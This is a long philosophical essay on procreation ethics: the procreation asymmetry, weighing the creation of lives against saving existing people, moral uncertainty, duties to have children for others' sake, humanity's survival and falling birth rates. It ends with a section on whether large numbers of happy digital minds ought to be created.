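Defenders of the procreation asymmetry take such cases to show that cost isn't the main reason we may decline to create happy people. Nobody has to carry Eve, raise her or pay for her, yet they think it wouldn't be wrong to decline to create her. They think it would be seriously wrong not to save a drowning stranger if you only had to press a button. They conclude that Eve's happiness doesn't have the requiring force that the stranger's life has.

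Chappell could reply that Eve's button, unlike his apple, requires you to act rather than refrain. But suppose a colony of people in torment will appear unless you press a button. Presumably most people would think you must press it. This duty requires an act and concerns people who don't exist yet, so neither feature can be enough to explain why you may leave Eve's button alone. The remaining difference is between happiness and misery. Chappell could attribute this difference to the weak asymmetry, but even a weaker requiring reason should be enough to require an act that involves no sacrifice. He would do better to say that our judgement about Eve is mistaken, and that thinking about a whole flourishing colony helps us see this.

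Sperm donation comes close to a real case in which creating someone takes little sacrifice. Suppose a man could give up a few hours so that a willing couple could have a happy child they would otherwise not have. Few people would say he acts wrongly if he declines. Chappell mentions the idea that people have a prerogative over their genetic material, which would excuse the man, but for a reason that has little to do with how much he would have to give up.

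McMahan has an argument that there is a reason to create the person who will live to 80, whatever most people think. It compares three outcomes that are otherwise alike:

- A new person lives happily to 80.
- A different new person lives equally happily, but only to 60.
- No new person exists.

An outcome in which a new person lives to 80 seems better than one in which a new person lives to 60. Suppose that the longer life is no better than having no new person. If this means that having no new person is at least as good as the longer life, then having no new person must be better than the shorter life. But having someone live 60 happy years surely isn't worse than having nobody. McMahan concludes that we should probably accept that creating the person who lives to 80 makes things better.

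The argument assumes that if one outcome isn't better than another, the other is at least as good. Someone who thinks that happy lives and non-existence can't be precisely compared will deny this. McMahan isn't sure that this reply fails, but he thinks its defenders have to explain how a benefit could matter when the alternative is a smaller benefit but not when the alternative is no benefit.

He rejects using an example of Parfit's to explain why you may create nobody, but must create the happier person if you create someone. In the example, you can save one or both of a stranger's arms, but only at a significant sacrifice to yourself. You may save neither, but if you help, you must save both. You have a strong reason to save even one arm, and you may do nothing only because helping requires such a sacrifice. That can't explain why you may create nobody when creating someone requires no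 sacrifice.

Even if McMahan is right about the reason, there may be no duty, and most people who accept the reason resist calling it a duty. His later comment on Belshaw is similarly cautious about the infant whose life at 30 you could improve without burdening anyone. It claims only that you have a moral reason to do this, "even if not a duty". If we can lack a duty to give someone who already exists a benefit that burdens no one, our reluctance to speak of a duty to Eve may have little to do with creation. But most people would probably be more willing to say that you must help the infant than that you have a duty to Eve.

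### Creating a life or saving one

Doctors, governments and charities can't do everything, so they would have to weigh any reason to create people against reasons to help those who already exist. McMahan imagines that you can either create a person who will live to 60 or save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80. Each option gives someone 60 good years. He assumes everyone would think it better to save the 20-year-old.

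This suggests that existential benefits weigh less than ordinary ones, but that is hard to reconcile with our other judgements. McMahan describes three ways of ensuring that someone lives to 80 rather than 60. We can create a person who will live to 80 instead of a different person who would live to 60, help a future person who will be born in any case, or help someone who is already alive.

Helping a future person seems as good as helping an existing one. Parfit argued that replacement, or causing a better-off person to exist instead of a different, worse-off one, is as good as helping a future person. In his example, we must cancel one of two medical programmes. If we cancel tests before conception, 1,000 disabled children will be born instead of 1,000 different children without the disability. If we cancel tests during pregnancy, 1,000 children will be born with a disability that doctors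 could have prevented. Many people agree with Parfit that it makes no difference which programme we cancel. But if Parfit is right, and helping a future person is as good as helping an existing one, then replacement is also as good as helping an existing person. McMahan finds this hard to accept and, faced with the choice, would save the existing person.

He tentatively suggests that we reject Parfit's view and give existential benefits less weight, at least when the recipient would otherwise never exist. For example, suppose a budget can either save the 20-year-old or create a number of people who will each have 60 good years. The table shows the value of each option in years, with the existential benefits multiplied by different weights.

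| Weight of existential benefits | Save one person | Create 5 people | Create 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 300 | 1,200 |
| One tenth | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| Zero | 60 | 0 | 0 |

At full weight, creating two people is better than saving one. At a weight of one tenth, we should save the 20-year-old if the budget could create fewer than ten people, and create people if it could create more than ten. At any weight above zero, however small, we should create people rather than save someone if creating them is cheap enough. To avoid this result without setting the weight at zero, we would have to deny that benefits to many created people can add up to outweigh one death.

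Settling on a weight is also difficult. McMahan considers a choice between creating someone who will live to 80 and giving an existing person two more years. Most of us would probably favour the existing person, but this requires a weight below one fortieth, because one fortieth of 80 years is two years. In another of his cases, you can either ensure that a person who will live to 80 comes into existence instead of a different person who would live to 40, or give five more years to a future person who would otherwise die at 60. If the weight is below one eighth, the five extra years count for more than the 40-year difference between the two possible people. McMahan finds it hard to accept that giving the extra years could be the better choice, so no single weight fits both judgements.

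One response is to give existential benefits two weights. They might count for one fifth as much as ordinary benefits when we choose between two possible people, but only one fiftieth as much when we choose between creating someone and creating nobody. McMahan mentions such a double discount, which would fit the common view that it matters more to have the happier of two children than to have a child at all. But it needs a rationale, because the created person gets the same 80 years in both cases.

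Parfit suggested that saving someone is also better than creating someone because it gives the benefit to a smaller population, so people are better off on average. McMahan agrees but points out that this makes almost no difference in a world with as many people as ours.

Defending abortion may limit how much weight one can give to existential benefits. Saving a newly formed embryo could give it 80 good years, as many as creating someone would. About two thirds of naturally conceived embryos die in the first few months of pregnancy, but no scientifically advanced society has made more than a trivial effort to save them. On McMahan's account of how bad death is, an embryo has only a very weak interest in its future. He adds that nobody thinks an existential benefit could matter more than an equal benefit to a fetus. Defenders of abortion who give little weight to the benefit to the fetus must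 therefore give little weight to the benefit to someone we could create.

However, one can defend abortion without treating the benefit to the fetus as small. If a woman's rights over her body allow her to refuse to carry a fetus however much it would gain, we can infer little about the weight of that gain from the fact that abortion is permissible. Chappell defends abortion in this way, by appealing to bodily sovereignty. He could accept that creating people matters a great deal while denying that anyone has to become pregnant.

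### The descendants of people we save

Saving lives also adds new people to the world. If safer roads prevent a young woman's death, she may have children and grandchildren who would otherwise never have existed. Broome pointed out that we routinely ignore these descendants, and he didn't know of any economist who had included their welfare when valuing road safety in practice.

Suppose a safety barrier saves a 30-year-old, who lives another 50 years and has six descendants who would not otherwise have existed. If each descendant lives 80 years, they have 480 years of life between them. If those years count fully, the barrier is worth 530 years instead of the usual 50, which gives the descendants' years no weight. If they count one tenth as much, it is worth 98 years, still nearly double the usual figure.

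If we counted descendants, we would also have a reason to prioritize saving people who are likely to have children. Two 30-year-olds might each gain 50 years of life from being rescued, but if only one of them wanted a family, saving that person could be worth ten times as much. Most people would find this unfair. They might object that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, and they could hold this view while also thinking that additional happy people make the world better.

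Road planners are a difficult case for the claim that demandingness alone explains why we have no duty to create. A planner who counts descendants doesn't have to carry or raise anyone, and the parents would have their children voluntarily. If the happiness of new people matters, and we usually ignore it only because creating them is burdensome, the planner has no excuse for leaving it out. Chappell would have to say that planners overlook something important or are entitled to favour people who exist anyway. The second reply might justify giving descendants less weight, but he thinks their happiness counts for something.

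The same omission occurs in decisions about things other than roads. The Economist reports that the official inquiry into the Titanic disaster recommended more lifeboats despite the expense. It says similar calculations are now routine, but economists very rarely count the descendants of people who are saved. In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome says that practical evaluations almost universally ignore changes in population, which he considers a mistake.

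Broome expected global warming to kill tens of millions of people, but it will also change how many people are ever born. He thinks we can ignore such changes in population only if adding people is neutral, and this neutrality can't be "greedy", meaning able to cancel out other effects. If the change in population could cancel out the killing, we couldn't even say that the warming is bad on balance, which he finds absurd. He concludes that there can be only one level of lifetime welfare at which adding a person is neutral, as on critical level theories. In *Cost‐benefit analysis and population* (2000), he adds that this level might be very vague, which partly restores the idea that adding people is usually neutral but has other incredible implications.

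We could make effects on population matter less by giving less weight to welfare the later it occurs. Broome objects that this would make the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars much worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. To avoid this, we could discount only what lies in our own future, but the value of an event would then depend on when we assessed it. An act that was right when we did it could later turn out to have been wrong, even if nothing unexpected had happened.

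Broome still leaves room for the view that we have no duty to create. A couple might do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better. He suggests that our belief that population is neutral may partly be about our responsibilities, and that we might even be entitled to ignore population when deciding what to do about global warming. Planners could then go on ignoring descendants, but he offers this only as a possibility and doesn't explain why we would lack such responsibilities.

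### Deciding when you don't know which view is right

Someone who has followed these disputes may still be unsure whether the happiness people would have is a reason to create them. They could treat this moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. You might take an umbrella even when rain is unlikely, because getting soaked would be much worse than carrying the umbrella for nothing.

Suppose that you have 20% credence, meaning that you are 20% confident, that creating a certain happy person is worth 50 units of value, and 80% credence that it is worth nothing. Creating the person would cost you 5 units. The expected value of creating them is

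0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0 = 10.

This is more than 5, so creating the person is better in expectation, even though you think their happiness probably counts for nothing. With these numbers, the same is true whenever your credence that their happiness counts is above 10%.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, defend this method for theories about the value of outcomes. They object to following whichever theory you find most likely, which here would mean not creating the person, because your favourite theory might have only 10% of your credence, and you could be 90% sure that it recommends a much worse option. The result of following your favourite theory also depends on how you count theories. If you split your 80% credence in the asymmetry equally among five versions of it, each gets 16%, and the view that happiness counts becomes your favourite at 20%.

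The expected value method faces a serious problem because it needs a common unit for theories that disagree about value. Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people at an average welfare of 50 with a population of 16 people at an average of 25. The average view ranks outcomes by average welfare, so it favours the smaller population by 25. The total view ranks them by total welfare, so it favours the larger one by 400 − 200 = 200. If you give each view 50% credence, the larger population seems to have a much higher expected value. But the average view doesn't fix the size of its units. We could multiply all its values by a million without changing its rankings, and the smaller population would then have the higher expected value.

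Greaves and Ord describe several ways of dealing with this. One is to set the scale using part of what matters that both theories agree about, when there is such a part. The total view can agree with presentism about how good it is to improve an existing person's health, even though presentism gives no value to the welfare of future people. The example with 50 units fits this approach, because you can measure your own loss of 5 units the same way on both theories.

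Another approach is to scale each theory so that the same amount is at stake on all of them. This reverses the result. If happiness counts, creating the person is better by 50 − 5 = 45. If it doesn't, creating the person is worse by 5. If we scale both differences to 1, the expected value is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so you shouldn't create the person. Greaves and Ord also mention that theories may come with their own fixed stakes, in which case you need to spread your credence over versions with higher and lower stakes.

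Theories with very large stakes can also dominate the calculation, even when you have little credence in them. If you have only 0.1% credence that creating a happy life is worth 50 units, but you could create 10,000 such lives, the expected value is 0.001 × 50 × 10,000 = 500 units. Greaves and Ord show that the total view can similarly come to dominate the average view when we add a single person whose life is good but below average. On the total view, the value of adding this person is the same whatever the size of the population, while on the average view, the harm shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

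Suppose the average welfare of existing people is 50, the new person's welfare would be 25, and you have 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view. If both views use the same units, adding the person is better in expectation once there are more than 98 existing people. If we multiply the average view's units by a million, adding the person is still better once there are about 99 million. So in a world of 8 billion people, you would in effect follow the total view, despite having only 1% credence in it.

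Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who would reject the method because of results like this. The results also depend on which theories you include. None of the theories in this part of their analysis gives a fixed negative value to adding someone with a good life. A critical level theory does if the person's welfare is below the critical level, and so do some anti-natalist theories. Suppose you have 20% credence that a happy life is worth 50 units, 70% that it is worth nothing and 10% that the pain in it makes it worth −200. The expected value is then 10 − 20 = −10, so the anti-natalist theory outweighs the other two. Greaves and Ord also leave out theories on which some outcomes can't be ranked, and many defenders of the asymmetry hold such theories.

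Even when creating someone has positive expected value, it may not be a duty. Greaves and Ord ask which outcomes are better, and they leave open whether we must always choose the best one. If you may give your own losses triple weight, your loss of 5 units counts as 15. That is more than the expected value of 10, so you may decline to create the person. But if you would lose only 1 unit, your loss would count as 3, which is less than 10. You would then have to create the person if the 50 units measure a requiring reason, even though you are 80% confident that their happiness gives you no reason to do so.

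## Duties to have children for the sake of living people or humanity's survival

People might have a duty to have children because others may need those children, even if a child's happiness is no reason to create it. Unlike a duty based on the child's own happiness, this duty would be owed to people who could complain if nobody fulfilled it.

A duty to have children for other people's sake is compatible with the procreation asymmetry. Plackovic (2022), in *Why (Even) an Anti-Natalist Should Accept a Duty to Procreate*, shows this with an analogy adapted from Frick. A tennis champion is deciding whether to play an amateur for charity. Everyone expects him to win, so the points he wins will do him no credit, but every point he loses will count towards an embarrassing defeat. The points alone give him no reason to play, but the charity does. Similarly, even if the goods in a child's life are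 no reason to create the child, other people's needs can be a reason, provided that the life would be good enough overall.

### Smilansky's eight considerations

Smilansky (1995), in *Is There a Moral Obligation to Have Children?*, argues that under certain conditions many people are under some moral requirement to try to have children and raise them. He thinks that this is only rarely a strict obligation, and that more often there are moderate considerations in favour. Plackovic lists eight that he offers:

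1. More human life adds impersonal value to the world.
2. Having children makes loving relationships with them possible.
3. Some relationships, such as marriage, include a tacit promise to have children.
4. Other people's expectations that we will have children carry moral weight.
5. A valuable form of life needs new people to continue it.
6. So do valuable family traditions.
7. Social and political institutions need new citizens.
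8. Future generations count on enough people being there to run services and the economy, so having no children burdens them unjustly.

Plackovic rejects the third as a general claim, since a couple can marry after agreeing to have no children. If a couple did promise to have children, they have a duty that immigrants can't fulfil for them. Adopting might fulfil it, depending on what they promised. A grandparent's disappointed expectations may matter, but hardly enough to outweigh the risks of pregnancy and the loss of freedom.

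Smilansky considers three objections: having children is too intimate a matter to be subject to duties to third parties, it interferes drastically with personal development, especially women's, and raising a child is too long and hard a commitment to impose on people who don't want it. He answers with extreme cases, such as Holocaust survivors who expect their families to continue as a moral victory over the Nazis. Plackovic points out that these cases show, at most, that people in extreme circumstances may have a duty to have at least one child. The considerations about institutions and services could apply more widely.

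### Gheaus's well-diggers

Anca Gheaus develops this idea in *Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?* (2015), which Plackovic discusses at length. She imagines a state where everyone gets water from a well in the garden. Volunteers dig and maintain the wells, and the others reward them fairly. Then nobody new wants the job. Unless people act together, everyone will die of thirst in twenty years, including some who are now children. Gheaus thinks the inhabitants have a duty to get some of their number to dig. Her argument about children is similar:

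1. Members of a community have a duty to help meet one another's basic needs.
2. If they have too few children, there will one day be too few workers to meet the basic needs of people who are alive now.
3. Only having more children would prevent this.
4. So the community has a pro tanto duty to have enough children.

The duty applies only when too few people choose to have children. Plackovic thinks only libertarians can reject the first premise. Narveson, in *Population and Having Children Now*, comes close to rejecting it. He holds that we have no general obligation to promote happiness, and that people should have as many or as few children as they want, if they can provide for them and injure nobody else.

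One might object that having children only postpones the disaster, because the new generation will also grow old and need support, and some generation has to be the last. Gheaus can reply that we owe the duty to our own compatriots, and that people who dig a well needn't guarantee water forever. But we would be creating people who will face the same predicament. A slow decline in population might be better than postponement or a sudden end to births, if each generation had enough younger people to support it.

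It is also unclear who would be obliged to have the children. Plackovic imagines two couples, the Goods and the Bads, who have agreed to keep one another from starving and need three children to work their land. The Bads drink heavily and would be violent parents, so the Goods should raise the three children and the Bads should compensate them. In general, Plackovic assigns the duty according to people's ability to reproduce, their ability to parent and how much they would have to sacrifice.

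Plackovic's approach works well for two couples but less well for a country of 50 million. It compares individual complaints without adding them up, and holds that a person who would starve has a stronger complaint than a reluctant parent. But in a large country, hardly any couple's decision determines whether someone starves, so an old person without a carer has a strong complaint against the community but a very weak one against any particular couple. More people may also meet Plackovic's criteria than the community needs as parents, and the criteria don't settle which of them may decline to have children.

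### Sharing the cost of the next generation

Childless people also rely on other people's children when they are old, since younger workers staff hospitals and pay taxes. According to the principle of fair play, people who benefit from a scheme should contribute a fair share if others bear the burden of running it. If parents bear most of the burden of raising these workers, childless people who contribute nothing seem to be free riding.

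Olsaretti (2013), in *Children as Public Goods?*, sees some merit in this argument, which treats children as a public good, roughly something that benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. She thinks a different argument is stronger. Societies deliberately set up pensions and public services that share out what grown-up children produce, so they should share the costs of children too.

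Fair play may require non-parents to contribute less than parents hope. In *Children as Public Goods: At What Cost?*, Shields argues that non-parents need only share the costs necessary to produce the public good. Suppose that raising a child who will become a capable worker costs £150,000, but children are entitled to an upbringing that costs £200,000. Non-parents could then refuse to share the last £50,000 without free riding. If society should pay for it anyway, there would have to be some other reason, such as the child's own claim to that upbringing.

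These are duties to pay, which a childless person can meet through taxes, and fairness doesn't require anyone to become a parent. If everyone offered to pay and nobody had children, there would be no parents to reimburse, but Gheaus's argument would still fully apply.

### Women, enforcement and using children as means

A community's duty to have children would in practice require particular women to go through pregnancy. Gheaus thinks the medical risks and the loss of autonomy count decisively against requiring this, at least until artificial wombs can replace pregnancy entirely. She also thinks a duty to raise children would demand too much under current arrangements, though it would become more plausible if society shared more of the work.

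Plackovic disagrees and compares the duty to conscription. A country defending itself may require fit people to risk their lives, but it exempts those unable to serve and owes soldiers pay and respect. Likewise, women for whom pregnancy would be dangerous would be exempt, and the others could demand compensation. Plackovic adds that a desire to avoid nine months of discomfort can hardly outweigh someone's interest in not dying of thirst.

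This remark understates what pregnancy involves and weighs one woman's burden against a disaster that her child alone wouldn't prevent. The second problem doesn't defeat the comparison with conscription, since one soldier rarely decides a war either. But conscription is easiest to defend when the danger is imminent and volunteers are too few. Low birth rates take decades to do their damage, which leaves time to try less intrusive remedies.

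Even if forcing people to have children is always wrong, they may still have a duty to have them. For example, we have a duty to be kind, though nobody may keep us under surveillance to make sure we are. Plackovic also thinks a state may enforce some duties without touching anyone's body. Some legal systems punish people who fail to carry out an easy rescue, and a state could offer rewards for having children. Plackovic accepts that punishing childless people would be highly implausible in most circumstances, especially where many others are having children.

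The third objection is that people who have a child to supply their society with workers use the child as a means. But Kant's principle forbids treating people merely as means, and parents who love a child and promote its interests also treat it as an end. If any ulterior motive were forbidden, it would also be wrong to have a child for the joy of raising one, and only parents who acted purely for the sake of the child's good life would be blameless. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can hardly insist on that motive, since on their view the child's good life is no reason to create it.

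Gheaus worries that children whose parents had them out of duty might be unloved or feel unloved. Plackovic expects that most of these parents would come to love their children anyway, but admits that the question is empirical and unsettled. If many parents did not, the children's complaints could defeat the duty.

### Immigrants, machines and adopted children

Gheaus's third premise, that only more births would help, is the easiest to doubt. A country with too few young workers could admit them from abroad. Plackovic replies that immigration can't work for the world as a whole, because someone somewhere has to have the children. A country that relied on it would also be free riding on the countries that bore the cost of raising the immigrants. But the host country could pay those countries back, and immigrants may send money home. As long as some countries have young people who want to move,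 immigration can fulfill a duty to one's compatriots. It would stop working if births fell too low everywhere.

Automation could reduce the need for births worldwide. Plackovic concedes that there would be no duty to procreate if machines did most of the necessary work and nobody had a strong complaint against letting our institutions end. In 2022 Plackovic dismissed such automation as science fiction, but the claim that more births are necessary weakens as machines take over more of that work.

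Adoption doesn't add future workers unless the child comes from abroad, which is a form of immigration. It can still fulfil part of the duty, because a community needs people to raise children as well as to bear them, and in Plackovic's example the Goods could raise a child of the Bads. Donating money is a more limited substitute for having children. *The Ethics of Procreation and Parenthood in Affluent Nations* (Andes 2021) discusses the worry that the money parents in rich countries spend on a child could save many children's lives if given to aid agencies. Such donations would meet basic needs now, but they wouldn't provide carers in fifty years for a country that had run out of young people.

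Concern for living people can also favour fewer births. Gheaus (2019) argues that we owe it to today's children to pass on a sustainable population. She suggests that one way to do this is to have fewer children and raise them in families with more than two parents, which would also give more adults the chance to be parents. *Procreative Generosity* (2023) accepts that we have reasons to have children for other people's sake but denies that these reasons are decisive.

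### Why humanity should continue

None of these arguments gives us much reason to care whether humanity still exists in 10,000 years. The total view does, because more generations would probably mean more happy lives. Frick calls this the Argument from Additional Lives and rejects it because it contradicts the asymmetry. James Lenman pointed out that the argument would also favour adding more people to the present generation, since on this view it makes no difference when the additional people live. Gregory Kavka accepted this result and thought God would do better to create two planets of equally happy people than one.

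Lenman concluded that it doesn't matter, impersonally speaking, whether humanity ends sooner or later. Many people find this hard to accept. Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that would make everyone alive infertile but so happy that they would be more than compensated, and thought it would still be wrong to let humanity die out this way. Samuel Scheffler observed that much of what we value, such as cancer research and cultural traditions, would lose its point if nobody came after us. Frick thinks this concern fades after a few generations and so can't explain why we should watch for asteroids that may be thousands of years away.

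Frick's own explanation, later published in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He points to our capacity for language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, and our art and science. We try to preserve endangered languages and species even when this benefits nobody in particular, and he thinks that caring about the survival of such things is part of valuing them. He concludes that each generation has a collective reason to help humanity survive. Other considerations could defeat this reason, for example if future lives would be too bleak to be worth living.

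On Frick's view, we have reason to have enough children to keep humanity going but no reason to make it more numerous, because valuing something's survival doesn't commit us to wanting more of it. Someone can want Aboriginal culture in Australia to survive without wanting it to have as many members as possible. Similarly, we don't regret that there were no human beings in the age of the dinosaurs.

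How many births this requires depends on how long we can wait. Johnston (2025), in *Reframing Low Birth Rates as an Existential Opportunity*, puts the replacement rate, at which each generation is as large as the one before, at 2.1 children per woman, and current rates at 1.6 in the United States and 0.7 in South Korea. The table shows how long a world population of 8 billion would take to fall to 10,000 if either country's rate applied worldwide and a generation lasted 30 years.

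| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Time to fall to 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 100% | Never |
| 1.6 | 76% | About 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 33% | About 370 years |

Frick's argument implies that the decline has to stop eventually, but not that couples must have more children now, since at the American rate there would be many centuries to change course. Where the decline should stop depends on what "humanity" covers. A few thousand people might be enough to preserve the species, but Frick also values cultural traditions and our sense of history, and it would probably take far more people to sustain modern science. *'Humanity'* also questions what the survival of humanity means, since people often talk as if humanity were something independent of the human beings who make it up.

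Frick's argument explains why we should preserve humanity now that it exists. It only partly answers Chappell's objection about the empty world, because it doesn't explain why a world of happy people would be better than one that had never contained anyone.

Other philosophers deny that preserving humanity for its own sake is a moral requirement. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues that on a contractualist view, extinction can be wrong only because it causes existing people pain, death or psychological trauma. This view seems to permit Glover's drug if everyone takes it willingly. Handfield thinks the most important reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Handfield also expects impartial reasons eventually to favour ending the species, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict of duties.

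### The debate about falling birth rates

According to Johnston, most people now live in countries with birth rates below replacement. German, Weston and Azab (2026) cite United Nations reports that the world's population will very probably start to shrink towards the end of this century. *After the Spike* (Spears and Geruso, 2025) is the best-known recent case for concern about depopulation. Morris, reviewing the book, quotes its three main claims: people worldwide will most likely choose to have too few children to replace themselves, a stable population would be better overall than a shrinking one, and nobody yet knows how to achieve stability.

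The second claim rests on two different kinds of argument. One is that people benefit other people. According to Bhowmick's *People, progress, and a world in decline*, Spears and Geruso credit human creativity with everything from vaccines to Beethoven and warn that a shrinking population would bring slower innovation and ageing societies. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can agree with all of this. But the argument depends on what additional people would contribute, so it would be weaker if machines produced the new ideas or if extra people did others more harm than good.

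The other argument appeals to a principle that Spears and Geruso call "More Good is Better", which says that, other things equal, it is better if there are more good lives. The principle applies whatever the additional people contribute, so it would count in favour of creating a happy hermit who never helped anyone. Defenders of the strict asymmetry reject it. It also supports more than a stable population, because it implies that a stable population of 10 billion is better than an equally happy one of 5 billion. Someone who accepts the principle but thinks we should aim for stability rather than growth would have to appeal to the drawbacks of growth or to what is achievable.

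A commenter in the online discussion *Debate: depopulation matters* objects that the principle begs the question. More good may be better, but more people would also bring more extreme suffering, and the principle provides no way to weigh the good against the suffering. This is a fair objection to moving from "more good" to "more people", though it doesn't show that the suffering would outweigh the good.

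In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf complains that Spears and Geruso make pronatalist arguments without using the word, and that they dismiss the possibility that future generations will want different things. The first complaint does not weaken their arguments. The second is more serious, because small differences in how many children people want add up over centuries, as the figures for the United States and South Korea illustrate.

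However, Spears and Geruso don't conclude that anyone has a duty to have children. Bhowmick quotes them as saying that asking people to have more children than they want is no solution, and that society should lift the burdens on parents and other carers. Some critics of pronatalism want much the same. Jacobin's *To Give Birth or Not to Give Birth* (2026) criticises both pronatalists and anti-natalists for missing the deeper problem that society leaves care to families and then moralises about it.

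Coercion would probably not work in any case. *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike* reports evidence from the book that governments have failed to change fertility trends by force, and compares China under its one-child policy with countries that had no such policy. It adds that restrictions on reproductive healthcare, as in Texas, can deter couples from trying for another child, especially those at high risk of miscarriage.

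## Whether happy artificial minds would have to be created in large numbers

Much of what excuses people from having children depends on how human beings reproduce. A woman has to carry the child, someone has to look after it for years, and a couple can have only so many. With an artificial mind, meaning a mind with moral status that runs on manufactured hardware, nobody would have to be pregnant, the new mind could be mature from the start, and making another might take little longer than copying a file. People could then build Eve's button.

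Nobody knows yet whether happy artificial minds are possible. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out that some theories of consciousness rule out conscious machines, others allow them and many don't address the question. They add that if people had an incentive to build conscious systems, the population of such systems could grow explosively because they would be easy to copy.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and flexible intelligence, which make a system a natural candidate for moral concern but don't prove it has moral status. In his median forecast, most of these minds are virtual friends, personal secretaries and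 game characters, so they would exist because customers wanted them. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, note that people might also create large populations of happy digital beings for ethical reasons.

### How a machine could get more welfare from less

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains more from any sacrifice other people make than they lose by it. Nozick used it to object to utilitarianism, which seems to require giving the monster everything. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which artificial minds could come to resemble it.

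Some of the nine considerations apply on almost any theory of welfare. Software copies quickly and exactly, and new hardware can pay for itself if the minds that run on it earn enough, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in centuries. Each mind would also be cheap to maintain, since it needs no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one. Electronic circuits are also so much faster than neurons that a humanlike digital mind could probably think thousands of times faster than we do. At 1,000 times our speed, it would live through 1,000 years of experience in one calendar year.

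Pleasure and pain evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, so our enjoyment of food depends on hunger, and boredom dulls most other pleasures. Engineers designing artificial minds could leave out these limits, along with much of the suffering. They might also make pleasures more intense than any we can feel. Shulman and Bostrom argue that our worst pains are probably stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no meal or sexual act adds nearly as much to its reproductive success per second.

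If welfare consists in getting what you want, engineers could make minds with desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that there be at least fourteen stars. Many philosophers would deny that satisfying such a desire makes a life go well. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a mind could instead want love, knowledge and achievement, and get close equivalents of them in virtual reality with few resources. They are more hesitant about minds with superhumanly strong desires, because the strength of desires is hard to compare between minds.

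On theories that count achievement or friendship as good in themselves, an artificial mind could pursue far more elaborate projects than ours without becoming discouraged, and maintain more and deeper friendships. The last of the nine ways concerns size, since it would be a coincidence if the human brain were the most efficient size for producing welfare. If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, it would be most efficient to build vast numbers of tiny minds, but if it grows faster, a few giant ones would be best.

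Shulman and Bostrom think there are so many routes that it is fairly safe to expect at least one to work. Having many routes does help if each might fail for its own reasons, but they all assume that machines can have welfare, and if that is false, none of them will work. According to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have argued for a link between attention and welfare that suggests a route to AI systems with a superhuman capacity for welfare.

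Shulman and Bostrom argue that failing to create super-beneficiaries would drastically reduce the value of the future if good new lives make the world better, but that we have no duty to create them if our duties are only to existing people. They consider the strict form of the latter view implausible, because it would give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Since we can't be sure which view is right, they think we may have "some moral reason" to create super-beneficiaries while still giving existing human beings special consideration. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, by another writer, calls this a "prima facie moral reason". Both phrases describe a reason that other reasons could outweigh, which falls short of a duty.

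### One person against 10,000 machines

An invented example shows how much depends on the theory. Suppose the same resources can either give an existing person 80 units of welfare or create 10,000 artificial minds with 8 units each.

| View | Value of helping the existing person | Value of creating the minds |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 80 | 10,000 × 8 = 80,000 |
| Existential benefits count one hundredth | 80 | 80,000 ÷ 100 = 800 |
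| Critical level of 10 | 80 | 10,000 × (8 − 10) = −20,000 |
| Procreation asymmetry | 80 | 0 |

Even at a weight of one hundredth, which is a severe discount, creating the minds is ten times better. If existential benefits have weight w and we can create n minds, creating them is better whenever 8 × n × w is more than 80, or n is more than 10/w. At a weight of one thousandth, creating 10,000 minds is exactly as good as helping the existing person. At one millionth, we would need more than 10 million minds. So for any fixed weight above zero, creating enough minds is better than helping the existing person. The same was true of McMahan's choice between saving a 20-year-old and creating people, but no hospital could create people cheaply enough for it to matter. It might matter if minds can be copied. The weak asymmetry, which gives happy new lives a small weight, would then protect existing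 people very little.

Moral uncertainty can have the same effect as a discount. If you have 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the asymmetry, and use a common scale for both, the 10,000 minds are worth 800 in expectation. If you are also only 1% confident that the machines would have any welfare, the figure falls to 8, and you should help the existing person. (The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Patrick Butlin gives about a 1% chance that current AI systems are conscious.) But with more than 100,000 minds, creating them is better again. The calculation assumes that any welfare they had would be positive. If each mind were as likely to be at −8 as at 8, the expected welfare would be zero however many were created.

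The critical level view counts against creating these minds only because each has a welfare of 8, below the threshold of 10. If the resources a mind needs rise in proportion to its welfare, an engineer could use the same resources to make 1,000 minds with 80 units each. Total welfare would still be 80,000, but on the critical level view the new minds would be worth 1,000 × (80 − 10) = 70,000. So the view affects which minds we should make more than whether we should make any. If even a few of Shulman and Bostrom's routes work, artificial lives could be well above any threshold that ordinary human lives can pass.

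That leaves the asymmetry as the only view in the table that protects the existing person whatever the number and quality of the new lives, though not every version of it does. Shulman and Bostrom mention asymmetric views on which we have no reason to fill the future with happiness but must make sure that its total welfare is above zero. If the future would otherwise have a total of −50,000, creating 6,250 minds with 8 units of welfare each would bring it to zero. Such a view could require mass creation, but only to offset misery. Someone who thinks that happiness in one life can't make up for suffering in another will reject this version.

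### When creation costs almost nothing

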